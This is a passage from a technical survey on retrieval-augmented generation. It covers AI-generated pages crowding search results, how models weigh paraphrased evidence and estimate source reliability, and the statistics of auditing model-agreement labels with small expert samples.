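The true shares are probably higher, because the detector missed 31% of test articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. That figure assumes that all the articles were AI-written. Neither study measured how many of the pages were wrong, and a page that a model has edited can still rest on a person's original research.

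The loss of independent sources can be hard to notice because answers may stay just as accurate. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and had a small GPT-5 model combine them into 20 new articles per question, written to rank well in searches. With all 20 added, the new articles made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy hardly changed. It went from 68.2% to 67.7% with a conventional keyword ranking, and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model ranked the results.

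Another model judged the new articles correct more often than the original pages. But all 20 came from the same ten originals, so a claim that appears in eight of the top ten results may trace back to a single page. Copy detection would work poorly here, because it works best on wholesale duplication and these articles mix and reword their sources. The researchers also tested deliberately misleading articles. These took 14% to 24% of the top ten places under the keyword ranking, while the language model excluded nearly all of them.

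Language models can treat such repetition as extra evidence. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave four models documents that opposed their first answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of one document changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases, while different documents changed it in 63% to 68%. But when a model changed its answer, it needed fewer documents on average if they were different, so independent support still had some extra effect. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites earlier work in which word-for-word repetition influenced models as strongly as real support from several sources.

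Retrieved text depends most closely on a model when the model wrote it. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026), who work for a company that sells search marketing, had models answer questions from web pages, turned some of the answers into articles, and added these to the pages for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. It also cited its own articles more often than others of similar quality. The questions had no single correct answer ("Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?"), so the experiment shows a loss of variety rather than accuracy. In two of the three designs, the researchers gave the model the articles directly instead of letting a search find them. Still, when a model checks a claim against an article it wrote, it tests only whether the claim agrees with its own earlier output.

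### Estimating the reliability of retrieved sources

A developer can limit retrieval to trusted sources, but *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that a curated collection can't cover every question. Open search covers almost everything, but its quality is uneven, so some methods try to estimate which sources are reliable.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) applies truth discovery to this problem. A model answers the same set of questions using each source's documents separately, and the method then alternates, as usual, between voting on the answers and reweighting the sources. A source's estimated reliability is the share of its answers that match the vote. To get the source's weight, the method multiplies that share by the number of sources and then subtracts one.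 With nine sources, an estimated reliability of 90% gives a weight of 7.1, and 10% gives −0.1.

The researchers tested the estimates on two politicians and a social media account, using Google News to check their claims.

| Source | Estimated reliability | Reliability according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17.5% | 16.5% |
| Politician B | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Social media account | 66.0% | 73.8% |

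The estimates are good, but PolitiFact had already rated the politicians' claims, so the news results probably included fact-checks of them. The researchers say the method is harder to apply to specialised topics, where there are few other sources to compare.

In simulations with nine sources, the method also stayed accurate when more than four were mostly false, while simple voting did much worse. This is probably because the false sources didn't all give the same false answers. The method has no step for detecting copies, so if most pages on a subject reword one mistaken article, it will rate them as reliable, as TruthFinder did with the flight websites.

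Other systems check where evidence comes from. *GauntletScore* counts evidence with a shared origin only once. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a review step after retrieval, meant to keep a system from presenting a source with a stake in the matter as independent. The paper doesn't measure how this step affects answers. Both approaches need a record of a page's origin, which rewritten articles often lack.

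### Auditing agreement with few labels

A developer can measure how reliable agreement between models is on a particular dataset by having experts label a random sample. The sample must include items the models agree on, because all the errors that agreement misses are among them. It should also include disputed items, to show how many correct labels the developer would lose by discarding those items.

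Suppose the models agree on 8,725 of the 10,000 claims in the example, and an expert finds that 18 of 300 sampled agreed labels and 50 of 100 sampled disputed ones are wrong. The dataset then contains roughly 520 agreed errors and 640 disputed ones, so flagging disagreement exposes about 55% of all errors. Checking only the disputed claims would have given no evidence of the other 45%.

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share p of the items are wrong, a random sample of n items contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on the error rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, or about 3/n. The table gives the sample size needed to put the error rate below a chosen limit with 95% confidence when the audit finds no errors.

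| Upper limit on the error rate | Sample size if the audit finds no errors | Sample size if it finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The developer should choose the sample size in advance, because adding items until the result looks good makes the limit too optimistic.

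A low limit on the overall error rate can hide a topic where most answers are wrong. Suppose the models agree on 10,000 items, and the only errors are 80 wrong answers in a topic of 100 items. The overall error rate is 0.8%, and a random sample of 99 items has a 45% chance of containing no errors. Sampling 20 items from every topic would almost certainly reveal errors in that one. Topics where popular misconceptions are likely, or where retrieval finds few sources, deserve larger samples.

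The strength of agreement matters for the same reason, since errors are usually more common where the vote was split. Scarinci and colleagues sampled unanimous and split votes separately in their audit of product records. The type of label also mattered, as the annotator overturned 5.0% of the unanimous "unknown" labels and none of the unanimous "incorrect" ones. A developer has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the items, as Scarinci and colleagues did, because pooling the samples would give too much weight to any group the audit oversampled.

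A developer who wants a limit on the error rate for each group needs a separate sample from each. If an audit of 400 labels finds no errors, it can set a limit of about 3% for each of four equally sampled groups, or 0.75% for a single group. Four separate limits are more useful if one of the groups contains the questions on which models share misconceptions.

The auditor should label items without seeing the models' answers, and should use sources the models didn't supply. If an auditor notices only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 299 supports a limit of 1.25% instead of 1%. Wrongly rejecting correct labels matters most for very low limits. An auditor who rejects one correct label in 500 would report about six errors in a sample of 2,995 even if every label were right. A second expert should therefore recheck each apparent error before the developer calculates the limit.
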